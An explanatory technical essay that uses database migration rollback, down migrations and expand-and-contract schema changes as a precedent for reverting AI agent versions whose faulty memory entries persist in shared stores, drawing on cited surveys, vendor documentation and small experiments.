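# Database migration rollback as a precedent for reverting what AI agents write

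## What remains when a faulty agent version is withdrawn

Rollback, in software engineering, means returning a running system to an earlier version after a new version turns out to be faulty. Rolling back program code is quick, because hosting services keep the earlier versions and can restart one at any time. But restoring the old code does not change the records that the faulty version wrote, such as orders, account settings and notes about customers, because they are stored in a database outside the code. The hosting service Heroku warns customers that its rollback command restores the program and configuration of an earlier release, but not "any state stored in add-ons or externally". Customers have to reconcile that state themselves.

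As with software that writes to a database, withdrawing a faulty version of an AI agent that keeps notes does not undo what it wrote. A team can take the agent out of service in minutes, but its notes remain, and the version that replaces it will read them.

### Databases, schemas and migrations

A relational database holds data in tables. Each row is one record (a customer, say), and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as an email address. The schema defines which tables exist, which columns they have and how the tables relate to each other. Programs depend on the schema, so if someone renames the email column, code that uses the old name stops working.

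Database schemas change as the businesses using them change. O'Reilly's *Evolving Your Relational Database*, a chapter on altering databases between releases, defines a migration as the set of statements that takes a database's structure from one version to another. Engineers also use the word for changes to the data, which often have to accompany structural ones, as when a full-name column is split into first name and surname. They usually keep migrations as scripts next to the program code so that code and schema change together. Many migration tools also let a developer write a down migration, a second script that is supposed to reverse the first.

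The O'Reilly chapter opens with a line from Edson Yanaga: "Code is easy; state is hard." State here means whatever a system has stored and carries forward. One reason state is harder is that last week's copy of a database lacks everything customers have done since, whereas last week's copy of a program is still intact.

### Agents and their memory

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. It takes a request, reasons about it, calls tools (such as a search of the order database or an email service) and then answers or acts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual design as episodic, meaning that the agent finishes its task, resets and loses whatever it learned. The survey contrasts this with agents that keep information between sessions, such as a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions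 for weeks or a customer-support agent that follows one case through many sessions.

Agent memory is what an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. It can be text, facts, summaries or vectors (lists of numbers that let software find passages with a similar meaning). The memory store is the database, file collection or index that holds it.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for one commercial product, describes a memory store as a collection of up to 2,000 text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The agent reads and edits the documents with the same file tools it uses for everything else. Several sessions can share one store, and each can read what the others write. Every change creates a separate version of the document that later edits do not alter. The service keeps these versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer.

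Some entries in an agent's memory store record what a user said. Others are derived from earlier entries, such as a summary of five conversations or a conclusion about what a customer probably wants. Because of these derived records, cleaning the store takes more than deleting the original errors. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, trace how one bad entry spreads. The agent retrieves an out-of-date fact, bases a claim on it, picks a tool because of that claim, gives a wrong answer, and then saves a new entry that contains the error. They write that "fault removal is not state recovery". Deleting the original entry leaves the entries derived from it in place, while emptying the whole store also removes everything the agent had right.

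### Canary releases

Most teams do not release a new version to all their users at once. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, with an evaluation that helps decide whether to proceed. For agents, the canary version is the new one, which handles a small share of real traffic on trial, while the stable version, which the team already trusts, handles the rest. If the trial goes well, the team promotes the canary version and treats both it and what it wrote as normal.

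Sending only a small share of traffic to a new release limits the damage if the release is faulty. In Google's worked example, a defective release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% if it serves everyone.

That arithmetic works for failed requests because they are over once they fail, whereas a write persists. Google cautions that the canary and the rest of the service may share data stores, so a bad canary can harm the part that never received the change. It also describes a subtler route, in which the canary's reply to one request alters the client's next request, which goes to the old version. A shared memory store opens such a route permanently. An entry that the canary writes on Monday can turn up in a conversation that the stable version handles on Friday, unless the team has kept the canary's writes separate.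 The 5% share limits how many entries the canary writes, but not how many later conversations those entries reach.

### Rolling back behaviour and rolling back state

An agent's behaviour depends mainly on its model, its prompt (the standing instructions given to the model), its tools and its code. A team can keep old versions of all four. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a complete version history for system prompts, reasoning instructions, tool permissions and decision boundaries. New versions should start at 5–10% of traffic. If one goes wrong, an automated rollback should restore the old behaviour in under five minutes, and teams should rehearse the rollback every quarter.

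AWS wants teams to explicitly mark a version as known to be good and to restore that baseline when a later version is faulty. The version just before the faulty one is a poor default, since it may have gone live only an hour earlier and not yet have been shown to work reliably.

Mechanically, this kind of rollback is a change of pointer. AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints* documents how it works in one product, where the "harness" is the managed software around the model:

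- Each update to the agent creates a new numbered version. It contains the choice of model, the system prompt, the tools, the memory settings and the limits, and it never changes afterwards.
- Users reach the agent through an endpoint, a named address that points to one version.
- To roll back, an operator runs one command that points the production endpoint at, say, version 2 again instead of version 3.

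The command copies nothing and reverses nothing. Version 2 was there all along. (It can fail if something that the old version relies on has gone in the meantime. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents*, an operator who has deleted an old version's knowledge bases can no longer return to that version.)

The AWS advice covers only configuration. It has no step for the memory entries that the faulty version wrote, and changing the pointer does not affect them. A frozen version can hold the memory settings, but not entries written after the freeze.

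Rolling back state is a separate operation. Heroku's feature for doing this with ordinary databases builds a copy of the database as it stood at a chosen past moment. This takes a while, and the live database keeps running unaffected until the customer replaces it with the copy. So far the comparison between databases and agents holds well, because in both cases one command restores the behaviour and leaves the stored data as it was.

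Restoring an old agent version can cause new faults when it reads memory that the withdrawn version wrote. tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't*, a practitioner's blog post from July 2026, describes a hypothetical case, made up of ordinary steps, in which a new prompt makes an agent invent refund amounts. The team restores last week's prompt in thirty seconds, but the agent gets worse. Its memory store is full of summaries in the new prompt's format, and under the old prompt the agent treats them as instructions from the user. Nobody has tested the old prompt with the newer memory.

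Old code usually stops with an error when a column is missing or renamed. A language model given an unfamiliar note interprets it anyway, without logging an error. Memory is also part of the model's input, along with the prompt, so it affects what the agent does. Ding and colleagues mention summaries that override fresh evidence months later only because the search ranks them higher. Reverting an agent to an earlier version therefore does not fully restore its earlier behaviour if the memory written since then remains.

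Researchers have given this little attention. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 27 offer any rollback mechanism. That count combines mechanisms that revert a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task, or undo an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind the rarest.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a shop with a 30-day refund window runs a support agent that handles 10,000 conversations a day and writes 3 memory entries in each. A canary version handles 5% of the conversations for four days, or 2,000 in total. Some of its entries record what users said, and the rest are its own inferences. It gets the refund window wrong in 200 of those inferences, writing entries such as "customer can still return the boots, refund window is 60 days".

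| Memory entries from the four days | Number |
|---|---|
| Stable version, all entries | 114,000 |
| Canary version, all entries | 6,000 |
| Canary version, what users said | 4,000 |
| Canary version, its own inferences | 2,000 |
| Inferences that state a 60-day refund window | 200 |

In the simplest arrangement, both versions use the same memory store. When the team points all traffic back to the stable version, the canary version stops writing, but all 6,000 of its entries remain. The 200 wrong ones are well-formed sentences on a plausible subject, so a format check would pass them all.

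### Three ways to deal with bad state

The team can put back an earlier copy of the data, apply an inverse to each bad change, or compensate.

**Restoring an earlier copy** sounds like the most thorough option. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for an exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever carries out the recovery must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. In the invented shop, the third condition fails as soon as the agent has told one customer about the 60 days.

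The larger problem is that restoring a saved copy erases changes made after it. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, in some runs let another writer change it afterwards, and then tried three recovery methods, for a total of 48 observations. Restoring the whole file always returned it to its starting content, but also erased any later writer's work. A merge that compared the versions kept later edits in a separate paragraph, but left the conflict unresolved where edits overlapped. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same weakness on a larger set of tasks that required undoing one change while keeping a valid later one. Restoring a full snapshot succeeded in 0 of 300 cases. These are small constructed tests, but the result hardly depends on their details, since a snapshot cannot contain changes made after it was taken.

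Restoring one document at a time does less damage. Anthropic provides no restore command for its memory stores, so an operator fetches the old version of a document and writes its text back as a new edit. The operator can set that edit to fail if the document has changed since they last read it, so that it doesn't overwrite newer changes. Someone still has to know which documents to restore.

**Applying an inverse** means running the opposite of the bad change, such as deleting the entry that the agent added or renaming the column back. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if there is a second action *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. A down migration is an attempt at such an inverse. Unlike restoring a snapshot, it is meant to undo only what the original change touched, so unrelated later work may survive.

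A write often destroys the information needed to reverse it. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for running several agents at once, therefore has every tool prepare its inverse beforehand. A tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and rows, and carries a separate script that can rebuild it from them. Even a simple inverse can leave something behind. When Waghmare and Sufi had an agent create a table in the small database program SQLite and then removed the table, an empty internal table for counting rows remained.

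**Compensation** offsets the old action with a new one instead of restoring the earlier state. Enterprise Integration Patterns gives the example of a company that mails a letter by mistake, then phones the customer and asks them to ignore it. Similarly, a bank that reverses a transfer ends up with two transfers on record and the right balance. In a memory store, compensation might be a new entry which states that the refund window is 30 days and that any entry with another figure is wrong. However, the agent may find the error without finding the correction, a problem that a bank balance doesn't have.

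Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, recommends compensation because restoring the original state can overwrite changes made by other running copies of the program. According to the guide, developers have to work out compensation for each application because it depends on business rules, such as whether a cancelled flight is fully refunded. The compensating action can also fail halfway, so each step has to be safe to repeat, and sometimes a person has to intervene.

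The three ways can give very different results for a sent email. Restoring the sender's database does not remove the message from anyone's inbox. *CoAgent* classes external mail and payments as having no inverse, and it holds such calls back until every agent with priority has committed its work. An apology may still compensate for the message if the recipient accepts it and has not yet acted on what they read. Microsoft advises developers to identify steps that cannot be undone in advance and place them after all the critical checks.

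## Why undoing a migration rarely restores the data

A developer usually writes a down migration together with the migration it is meant to reverse, before either script has run on real data. A simple pair looks like this in SQL, the language in which programs give instructions to relational databases:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN nickname text;

-- down
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN nickname;
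```

The migration tool runs the up script when the new release goes out and records that it did. If the team wants to go back, the tool runs the down script and updates its record. On a developer's laptop, the two scripts cancel out. But if the up script added a nickname column and customers have been filling it in for a week, the down script deletes all the nicknames, and running the up script again restores only an empty column.

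### When two old records become one

Some migrations also destroy data on the way up. Suppose a shop stores first and last names separately, and a migration merges them:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN full_name text;
UPDATE customers SET full_name = first_name || ' ' || last_name;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN first_name;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN last_name;
```

The double bars join pieces of text. A down script would have to take each full name apart again, but two different customers can end up with the same one:

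| First name | Last name | Full name after the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Ann | Smith | Mary Ann Smith |
| Mary | Ann Smith | Mary Ann Smith |

A script that splits at the last space gets the first customer right and the second one wrong, and it reports no error.

Mathematically, the migration is a function *f* that turns each old state of the database into a new one. An exact inverse *g* would satisfy *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s* for every old state *s*. If *f* turns two different old states into the same new one, no such *g* exists, because a function can't return both old states for the same input.

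Auge and Heuer (2022), in *Enhanced Inversion of Schema Evolution with Provenance*, sort 15 common schema changes by how much of the old data one can recover from the new. About half have an exact inverse, including renaming a column, copying a table and adding a column, but merging two columns and dropping a column do not. When a release makes several changes in a row, the sequence is only as reversible as its least reversible step.

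### When new data has no old form

Data added after a migration can make it impossible to reverse cleanly, even if the migration itself lost nothing. Suppose a customer with only one name signs up as "Sukarno" after the first and last name columns are merged. The migration always puts a space between the two names, so no pair of names could have produced that entry, and the down script has to fill the old columns by an arbitrary rule. Van der Herten gives a simpler case in *Why I don't use down migrations*. If a release adds a table and users create records in it, the schema has no place for those records after a rollback.

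Auge and Heuer count adding a column as exactly reversible, while Atlas, a company that sells a migration tool, warns in *The Myth of Down Migrations* that reversing the same change destroys data. Both are right, because Auge and Heuer compare the table before and after with nothing written in between, whereas Atlas has in mind a live service, which may write data to the new column before the change is reversed.

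### Keeping what the migration discards

Research on two-way conversion between data formats gives a more exact account of what the way back requires. Foster, Greenwald and colleagues (2007), in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, call a pair of such conversions a lens. One function, *get*, computes a simplified view *v* from a source *s*. The other, *put*, takes the original source and an edited view, and returns an updated source. A lens is well behaved if it obeys two laws:

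- *put*(*s*, *get*(*s*)) = *s*. Taking the view and putting it back unedited leaves the source exactly as it was.
- *get*(*put*(*s*, *v*)) = *v*. Putting back an edited view and then taking the view again gives the edited version, so no edit gets lost.

In a migration, the old database is the source and the new one is the view. The up script corresponds to *get*, and *put* converts the data back. However, *put* can use both the old source and the new data, while an ordinary down script has only the new data. Foster and colleagues explain that without the source, the conversion can avoid losing data only if it is one-to-one in both directions.

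In their example, an address book lists a phone number and a web address for Pat and for Chris. The view shows only the phone numbers. In the view, someone changes Pat's number, removes Chris and adds Jo. When *put* writes these edits back, it takes Pat's web address from the source. The source has none for Jo, so *put* fills in a default. A record added after the conversion may therefore need an invented value, even when all the old data is available.

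A team can make an inverse possible without keeping the whole old database. It can store what database theorists call a complement, which includes at least all the information missing from the new form. The team stores some *c*(*s*) beside *f*(*s*), chosen so that different old states always give different pairs (*f*(*s*), *c*(*s*)). For the merged names, the length of each customer's first name is enough. "Mary Ann Smith" splits into "Mary Ann" and "Smith" if the stored length is 8, and into "Mary" and "Ann Smith" if it is 4.

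Auge and Heuer get the same result for a table that combines a student's points from two modules. If the total is 5 and a side table shows that one module gave 2, the other must have given 3. This works only if the combining function can be reversed in this way and the database records which original row each value came from.

The complement also has to stay up to date. If Mary Ann Smith changes her name to Maria Smith and nobody updates the 8, the down script will cut the name after "Maria Sm". *Living in Parallel Realities* (Herrmann, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) describes a research system that does this upkeep automatically. It keeps the otherwise lost information in auxiliary tables and passes every write to both the old and new forms. When a migration drops a column, the developer must supply a rule for filling that column in later rows. In one example, a phone app shows only the most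 urgent tasks and has no priority column, so any task a user enters there gets priority 1 in the old table.

The two lens laws do not guarantee that one can undo an edit. *Retentive Lenses* (2020) points out that a conversion can obey both and still erase data outside the view during an update. In the address book, if someone removes Chris and then adds the same entry back, Chris returns with the default web address, because the first *put* threw the real one away. Nakano (2019), in *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws*, gives the condition that rules this out:

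*put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *get*(*s*)) = *s*

The condition requires that putting the original view back restores the source, whatever the edit in between. It holds for any well-behaved lens in which a second *put* completely overrides the first, so that *put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *v*′) = *put*(*s*, *v*′). Setting *v*′ to *get*(*s*) reduces *put*(*put*(*s*, *v*), *get*(*s*)) to *put*(*s*, *get*(*s*)), which equals *s* by the first law. To meet the condition, a system has to keep hidden data even for deleted records.

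### Why many teams only roll forward

Many engineers have given up on down migrations. The engineer who wrote the Atlas article recalls working on projects with thousands of down scripts and never applying one to a real environment. The company has interviewed many software engineers and found only one team that routinely ran down scripts in production, and even that team was unhappy with how the scripts worked.

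Lost data is one reason. Another is that a down script assumes the up script finished. If a migration should add two columns but stops after the first, the down script tries to remove both and fails on the missing one. Release tools also roll back by fetching the previous release's files, which do not include the down script because the developer wrote it for the later release. Van der Herten adds that down scripts are probably the least tested code in most applications built with Laravel, the web framework he uses.

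Prisma, a toolkit that connects programs to databases, has no down command. According to Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery*, undoing a change means writing another migration, which adds a reversal to the history and leaves the original change on record. If the new migration drops a column, the developer should first copy any data worth keeping into another table. An earlier version of the page read, "A rollback does not resurrect data." Rickard, in *Pitfalls of Database Migrations*, argues more generally that a down migration good enough to deal with existing data is just another forward migration.

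The main argument for rolling forward is that an engineer who writes the repair after the fault appears can see which steps ran and what users have written since. The engineer can also use outside information, which for the merged names could mean looking up first names in old invoices. The drawback is that the fault stays live while someone writes and tests the repair, often under pressure. The evidence that rolling forward works better in practice consists of engineers' recollections and vendors' advice, with no counts of how often either kind of repair fails.

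### When a down migration is safe

Some migrations can be reversed without losing data. Renaming a column is one example, because any data stored under the new name also fits under the old one. Reversal is also harmless if the table or column the migration added is still empty, or if the data doesn't matter, as on a developer's laptop or a test server.

After arguing against down scripts, Atlas introduced its own rollback command, so it has a commercial interest in the weaknesses of prewritten scripts. Its comparison page promotes the command as an alternative to the scripts of a competitor, Flyway. The command inspects the current database and determines which statements will return it to the chosen version. By default, it checks that a table or column is empty before dropping it, and stops if it finds data. On PostgreSQL, it can run the whole rollback as a single transaction, so a failure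 leaves the database unchanged. MySQL does not allow this for structural changes, so Atlas reverses one statement at a time and records its progress, which lets an operator resume after a failure.

This is an improvement for half-finished migrations, but it does not restore lost data. In one of Atlas's own examples, the rollback re-creates a dropped column, account_name, but cannot restore its old values. The emptiness check also stops the rollback if users have already written to a new column, as they usually have in production. Stopping is better than deleting their data, but the team still needs a forward repair.

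### Consolidation merges memory entries

Agent memory goes through something like a migration whenever a language model consolidates it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, describes consolidation as turning new records of events into general long-term knowledge. Some systems merge nearly identical entries, and others merge whole clusters. The survey notes that this can erase unusual events and exceptions.

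*PSD* (2026) includes a typical instruction, which tells the model to combine a new entry and an old one "seamlessly" into one value if they state the same fact. The combined value is easy to read but hard to separate into its sources. In the shop with the 30-day refund window, suppose one entry records that a customer wants to return her boots, and the canary version adds that the refund window is 60 days. A model that merges them might store "Customer plans to return the boots within the 60-day window". Deleting this sentence also deletes what the customer said, and nothing in it shows which half came from the canary version. Like the merged names, consolidation is many-to-one, so the model could have written the same sentence if the customer herself had mentioned 60 days by mistake.

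*MEMOIR* (2026), a system that manages an agent's memory over its whole life, loses information about importance when it merges entries. It replaces a cluster of entries with one new entry if the new text passes two checks and is short enough relative to the combined length of the originals. The new entry takes the highest importance score in the cluster. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.9, and so do scores of 0.9 and 0.8, so the lower score can't be recovered from the new entry. *MEMOIR* retires outdated entries more carefully, in a way that it can reverse.

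A database migration usually runs once, while an agent consolidates its memory repeatedly. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks a customer's favourite skincare brand through repeated rewrites of a summary. In session 8, the brand was at word 136 of 340. By session 30, the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the brand was at word 1,164. The next rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the software cut text from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a more sudden loss, "context collapse", in which a model rewrites everything it has stored into a much shorter, less informative text.

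Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured what such rewriting costs. They took 19 puzzles that the model GPT-5.4 could solve every time without any memory, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions, updating its memory after each puzzle. After ten rounds it solved only about half of the same puzzles. In a separate test on a longer stream of puzzles, they changed what the model could do to its earlier entries:

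| What the model could do when updating its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Add entries, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add entries, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step. Their figures make that doubtful, since banning rewriting gained 6.8 points and also hiding the earlier entries gained another 20. The figures do support keeping the raw records, which gave the best result. These are puzzle scores, so they measure how useful the memory was, and only indirectly how much of the original someone could recover from it.

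Writes made after consolidation also cause problems when an agent's memory is rolled back, but these are less visible than in a database. A text store accepts any text, so a later note can be added to an older copy of the memory without an error. But if that note reads "customer asked for another week on top of that", and the merged entry about the 60 days is gone, a later reader cannot tell what the extra week adds to.

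### Running consolidation a second time

A team that still has the old data can correct a faulty database migration script and run it again. The same script normally gives the same result on the same data, so the new result differs from the faulty one only where the correction changes it.

Consolidating the same entries again can produce a different summary, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. The order and grouping of the entries matter too. When Zhang and colleagues let the model consolidate all 19 puzzles in one pass, it kept solving every one, even after 50 rounds. In tests on simulated household tasks, updating batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than consolidating the whole pool at once.

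It is harder to tell how much comes from randomness alone. The team repeated one experiment ten times on 33 puzzles, and average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation. Results varied by about 5 points between runs in both conditions, so the variation may come from the solving rather than from differences between the memories.

If the shop removed the 200 wrong entries and consolidated the rest again, entries unrelated to refunds might also change. The team would have to test the result as it would a new release.

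### What a corrective entry needs

The agent's version of rolling forward is a corrective entry, a new note recording that an earlier one is wrong. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, explain what such a note needs to work. In their example, an assistant records a client's budget as $30,000 and later changes it to $50,000. A week after that, the user says the $50,000 was a mistake but doesn't repeat the right figure. The assistant can recover only if it has kept the $30,000 and a link showing that the $50,000 replaced it.

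One study tested recovery on 140 constructed cases, in which a wrong update replaced a correct value and a later message withdrew the update. The study's system, which keeps replaced values and links them to their successors, recovered the correct value every time it had recorded the wrong update. It never did so when it was set not to keep old values, and neither did Graphiti, a memory product that keeps old values but has no operation for reinstating them. A plain archive of all the messages did surprisingly well, at 97.9% when the withdrawal came right after the error and 92.0% when 32 unrelated messages came in between. So in this simple setting, keeping the original text provides most of the benefit, and the links close the remaining gap. Some systems, such as *ChronoMem* (2026), keep version histories of the whole memory.

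The original entries are thus the complement that makes an inverse possible. They are of limited use without a record of which summaries came from which entries, and Ding and colleagues note that lossy consolidation destroys that record. The storage needed for raw records also grows without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to condense them.

A correction also has to be applied to the right entry. A database finds the row to correct by its key, such as a customer number. In agent memory, the software has to work out from the wording whether two notes concern the same thing. "5K PB" and "personal best over 5 km" are two names for the same fact, and in one test stream Qin and Lu's system initially filed 239 attributes under 346 names. It now compares the names by similarity of meaning and uses a model to confirm each match. In the shop, a single new entry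 stating that the refund window is 30 days would probably not displace 200 notes about particular customers and their boots, since each of those is filed under a different subject. The team would have to correct each note separately, so it would need a list of what the canary version wrote.

The correction should also state whether the old value is out of date or was never true. Qin and Lu use separate labels for the two, because a runner's former best time still correctly answers a question about the past, while a 60-day refund window was never correct. And the agent has to stop retrieving the old note as if it were current.

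In the refund case, the team can write the correction without the earlier entries because the right value is in the shop's policy. But it needs those entries if the canary version has overwritten something only the customer knew, such as a shoe size.

The good recovery figures come from tests with clearly stated updates. In ordinary conversation, people often mention a change in passing, and the software misses it or records it under a new subject. When Qin and Lu ran their system on realistic chat histories, even a larger fact-extraction model spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 separate subjects. Most facts therefore had no link to an earlier value that a later correction could restore.

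## Adding the new form before removing the old

A team uses a down migration to try to rebuild the old form of the data after a migration has destroyed it. Expand-and-contract avoids this by leaving the old form in place. The team adds the new form next to it, moves the programs over one release at a time, and removes the old form only when nobody expects to roll back.

The team needs those intermediate releases anyway, because code and schema can't change at the same instant. To keep a service online, the team installs new code on one machine after another, so for a while old code runs against the new schema. Willison (2023) points out in *Database Migrations* that each schema change therefore has to leave the existing code working.

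### One column change in six steps

Barnett, in *Backward compatible database changes*, a guide from the database company PlanetScale, divides such a change into six steps. Suppose the shop wants to merge first and last names into one column, and call its original program version A. The steps are then:

1. Add an empty full_name column. Version A carries on as before, provided the column may stay empty or has a default value.
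2. Release version B, which writes every name in both forms (a dual write) but still reads the old columns.
3. Backfill full_name for customers who signed up before step 2.
4. Release version C, which reads full_name but still writes both forms.
5. Release version D, which reads and writes only full_name.
6. Drop the first_name and last_name columns.

In the table below, returning to version A is "free" if the team only has to reinstall the old code and doesn't have to change the data.

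| Step | Versions that can run | Return to version A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the new column | A | Still running |
| 2. Write both forms | A and B | Free |
| 3. Backfill | B | Free |
| 4. Switch reads | B and C | **Free for the last time** |
| 5. Stop writing the old form | C and D | Needs recent names converted back |
| 6. Remove the old columns | D | Needs a backup or an inverse script |

Version A must be off every machine before the backfill starts. Prisma's *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database* requires that no running version still write only the old form. Otherwise, a customer who signs up through version A after the backfill has an empty full_name, and version C's greeting leaves her name blank. For the same reason, a team that rolls back to version A and later retries the migration has to repeat the backfill. Prisma combines the backfill and the switch of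 reads in one release, which saves time but leaves less opportunity to check the copied data before customers see it.

Barnett writes that the method allows a rollback without data loss at any step, but that claim is too strong for the last two. After step 5, a new customer's name exists only in full_name, so version A would show no name for her. Someone would have to split the recent names, which would introduce errors. Even at step 4, version C has to fill both old columns for a customer whose only name is "Sukarno".

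Experienced teams delay step 6. GitLab takes three releases to drop a column, according to its *Avoiding downtime in migrations*. The first makes the code ignore the column, the second drops it, and the third removes the instruction to ignore it. GitLab says it does this because its running processes keep the list of a table's columns they loaded at start-up and can fail when one disappears, and because a drop is hard to reverse. If another team might still use the column, Barnett suggests renaming it before dropping it, so that any forgotten program stops with an error but no data is lost.

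### Why Google's F1 adds an index in stages

Versions A and B can share a customer table because neither changes anything the other uses. An index is harder to share. It is a separate list that lets a database find rows by a value such as an email address without scanning the whole table.

*Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae, Rollins and colleagues, 2013) describes how Google changed the schema of F1, the database behind its AdWords advertising business. Hundreds of F1 servers read and wrote one shared store, and each kept its own copy of the schema in memory. Google had no reliable list of the running servers, so it could not switch them all to a new schema at once.

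Suppose the new schema adds an index on email addresses. A server with the new schema inserts a customer and adds an index entry for her. Then a server with the old schema deletes the customer. The old schema doesn't include the index, so the server leaves the entry behind, and a search that uses only the index returns the deleted customer. If that server instead inserts a customer, it adds no index entry, and the search misses her.

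F1 prevents both errors by taking the index through two intermediate states:

| State of the index | Server inserts a row | Server deletes a row | Searches use the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Adds no entry | Leaves any entry behind | No |
| Delete-only | Adds no entry | Removes the entry | No |
| Write-only | Adds an entry | Removes the entry | No |
| Public | Adds an entry | Removes the entry | Yes |

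The backfill runs once every server has reached write-only, and only then does the index become public.

Servers in neighbouring states can work together safely. When some are in absent and others in delete-only, no server adds index entries, so none can be left behind. When some are in delete-only and others in write-only, only some servers add entries, but all of them remove entries. Some rows may lack an entry, but no search uses the index yet. When some are in write-only and others in public, every server maintains the index, and the backfill has already added the missing entries.

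The errors return if servers are two states apart. An absent server leaves behind an entry that a write-only server created, and a delete-only server inserts rows that a public server can't find. F1 therefore allows at most two schema versions at once. It can't allow only one, because the servers switch at different times. Rae and colleagues say a protocol could allow more than two, but that it would be much harder to reason about and of little use.

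F1 enforces the limit with a lease. Each server must re-read the schema every few minutes, and shuts down if it can't. The storage layer rejects any write that relies on an expired schema, and the software making the change waits at least one lease period before moving to the next state. A change without a backfill takes 10 to 20 minutes. Over about ten weeks and 19 schema changes, the median read took 3.5% longer during a change, and the median write took 67% longer.

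Rae and colleagues also prove that if a step from one schema to another is safe, so is the reverse step. To remove an index, F1 goes through the same states in reverse and deletes the entries just before the last step. An operator can back out of a half-finished change the same way.

### Memory formats that two agent versions can share

Additive changes also work for the structured parts of what an agent saves. LangChain's software for building agents stores an agent's working state in checkpoints so that a conversation can stop and resume later. LangChain's *Managing State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions* lists what happens when a new version of an agent reads an old checkpoint. Adding a field with a default value is safe, and so is removing an unused field. If a developer renames a field, the old value is lost and the new field gets the default. Adding a required field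 without a default causes an error.

After a rollback, the old version reads checkpoints that the new version wrote. An added field should still do no harm, since the software ignores data for fields it doesn't have. A removed field may cause trouble, because the old version may need a value that the new one never saved. The database method also solves this problem by having the new version keep writing the old field until the team no longer expects to restore a version that reads it.

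Much of an agent's memory is free text, with no fields to compare. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when one model reads memory that another wrote, in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They used 48 invented histories with 160 questions each, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When the models stored facts under a fixed schema (project A, deadline, Friday), changing which model wrote the memory moved the reader's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With free notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other.

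Before a release, a team usually tests whether the new version can use the old version's notes. After a rollback, the old version has to use the new version's notes, and for free text the earlier test is a poor predictor of how well that will work. Part of the difference may come from the quality of the notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%, so a model could do better with inherited notes than with its own. Both models are also small, so the size of the effect may not be the same in the models that companies now use.

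If each entry is tagged with its format and the agent version that wrote it, an agent can skip entries it can't interpret. In the hypothetical case from tianpan.co, the agent running the restored prompt could have skipped the summaries in the newer format. In the same case, a platform team had renamed a tool from lookup_order to orders.search, so last week's prompt referred to a tool name that no longer existed. Expand-and-contract would have kept both names working until the team no longer needed the old prompt.

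F1's two-version limit is harder to copy. A canary release runs two agent versions, but an agent may also pause for days while it waits for someone's approval. LangChain's *Backward compatibility* warns that a paused conversation will fail when it resumes if a developer has renamed or removed the step where it paused, because the software looks for the step by its saved name. A team could give paused conversations an expiry time, as F1 does with its servers.

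Memory entries last even longer, and a store may hold notes from every agent version of the past year. F1 fills in missing data before anyone can read the new form. The equivalent for free-text memory would be having a model rewrite all the old notes, which risks the same losses as consolidation.

### Deleting the old form too early

At DigitalOcean, deleted knowledge bases block a rollback, which is an example of doing step 6 too soon. The same rule covers an old version's guardrails and its connections to other agents and functions. Any of these may look unused once the new version is live.

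A delay like GitLab's would help, but "one release later" is too soon for agents if the team follows AWS's advice to return to a known-good version, which may be several releases old. The deletion has to wait until the team's known-good version is one that doesn't need the resource.

The original conversations should be among the last things deleted. Goyal and Ray tried to repair notes that a new model had inherited. Across 48 histories, rewriting the notes without the original history never restored the model to 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Repairing them with the original history reached that level in 34 of the 48 in one of the two directions.

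### Old and new entries both reach the agent

A program that uses SQL specifies which columns to read, so `SELECT full_name FROM customers` returns the same result whether or not the old name columns still exist. Keeping the old form takes some storage and some extra writes, but it can't change a query's result.

An agent usually finds memory entries by comparing vectors and gives the model the closest matches. An old entry and its replacement concern the same subject, so both are likely to match. Expand-and-contract fails for agent memory mainly because the agent can read either form as soon as both are in the same searchable store.

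*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often this happens, using real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. In one entry, the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe, and in a later one he rides for TotalEnergies. Both entries match a question about his current team about equally well. Across 468 such questions, a standard vector search ranked an outdated entry first 53% of the time.

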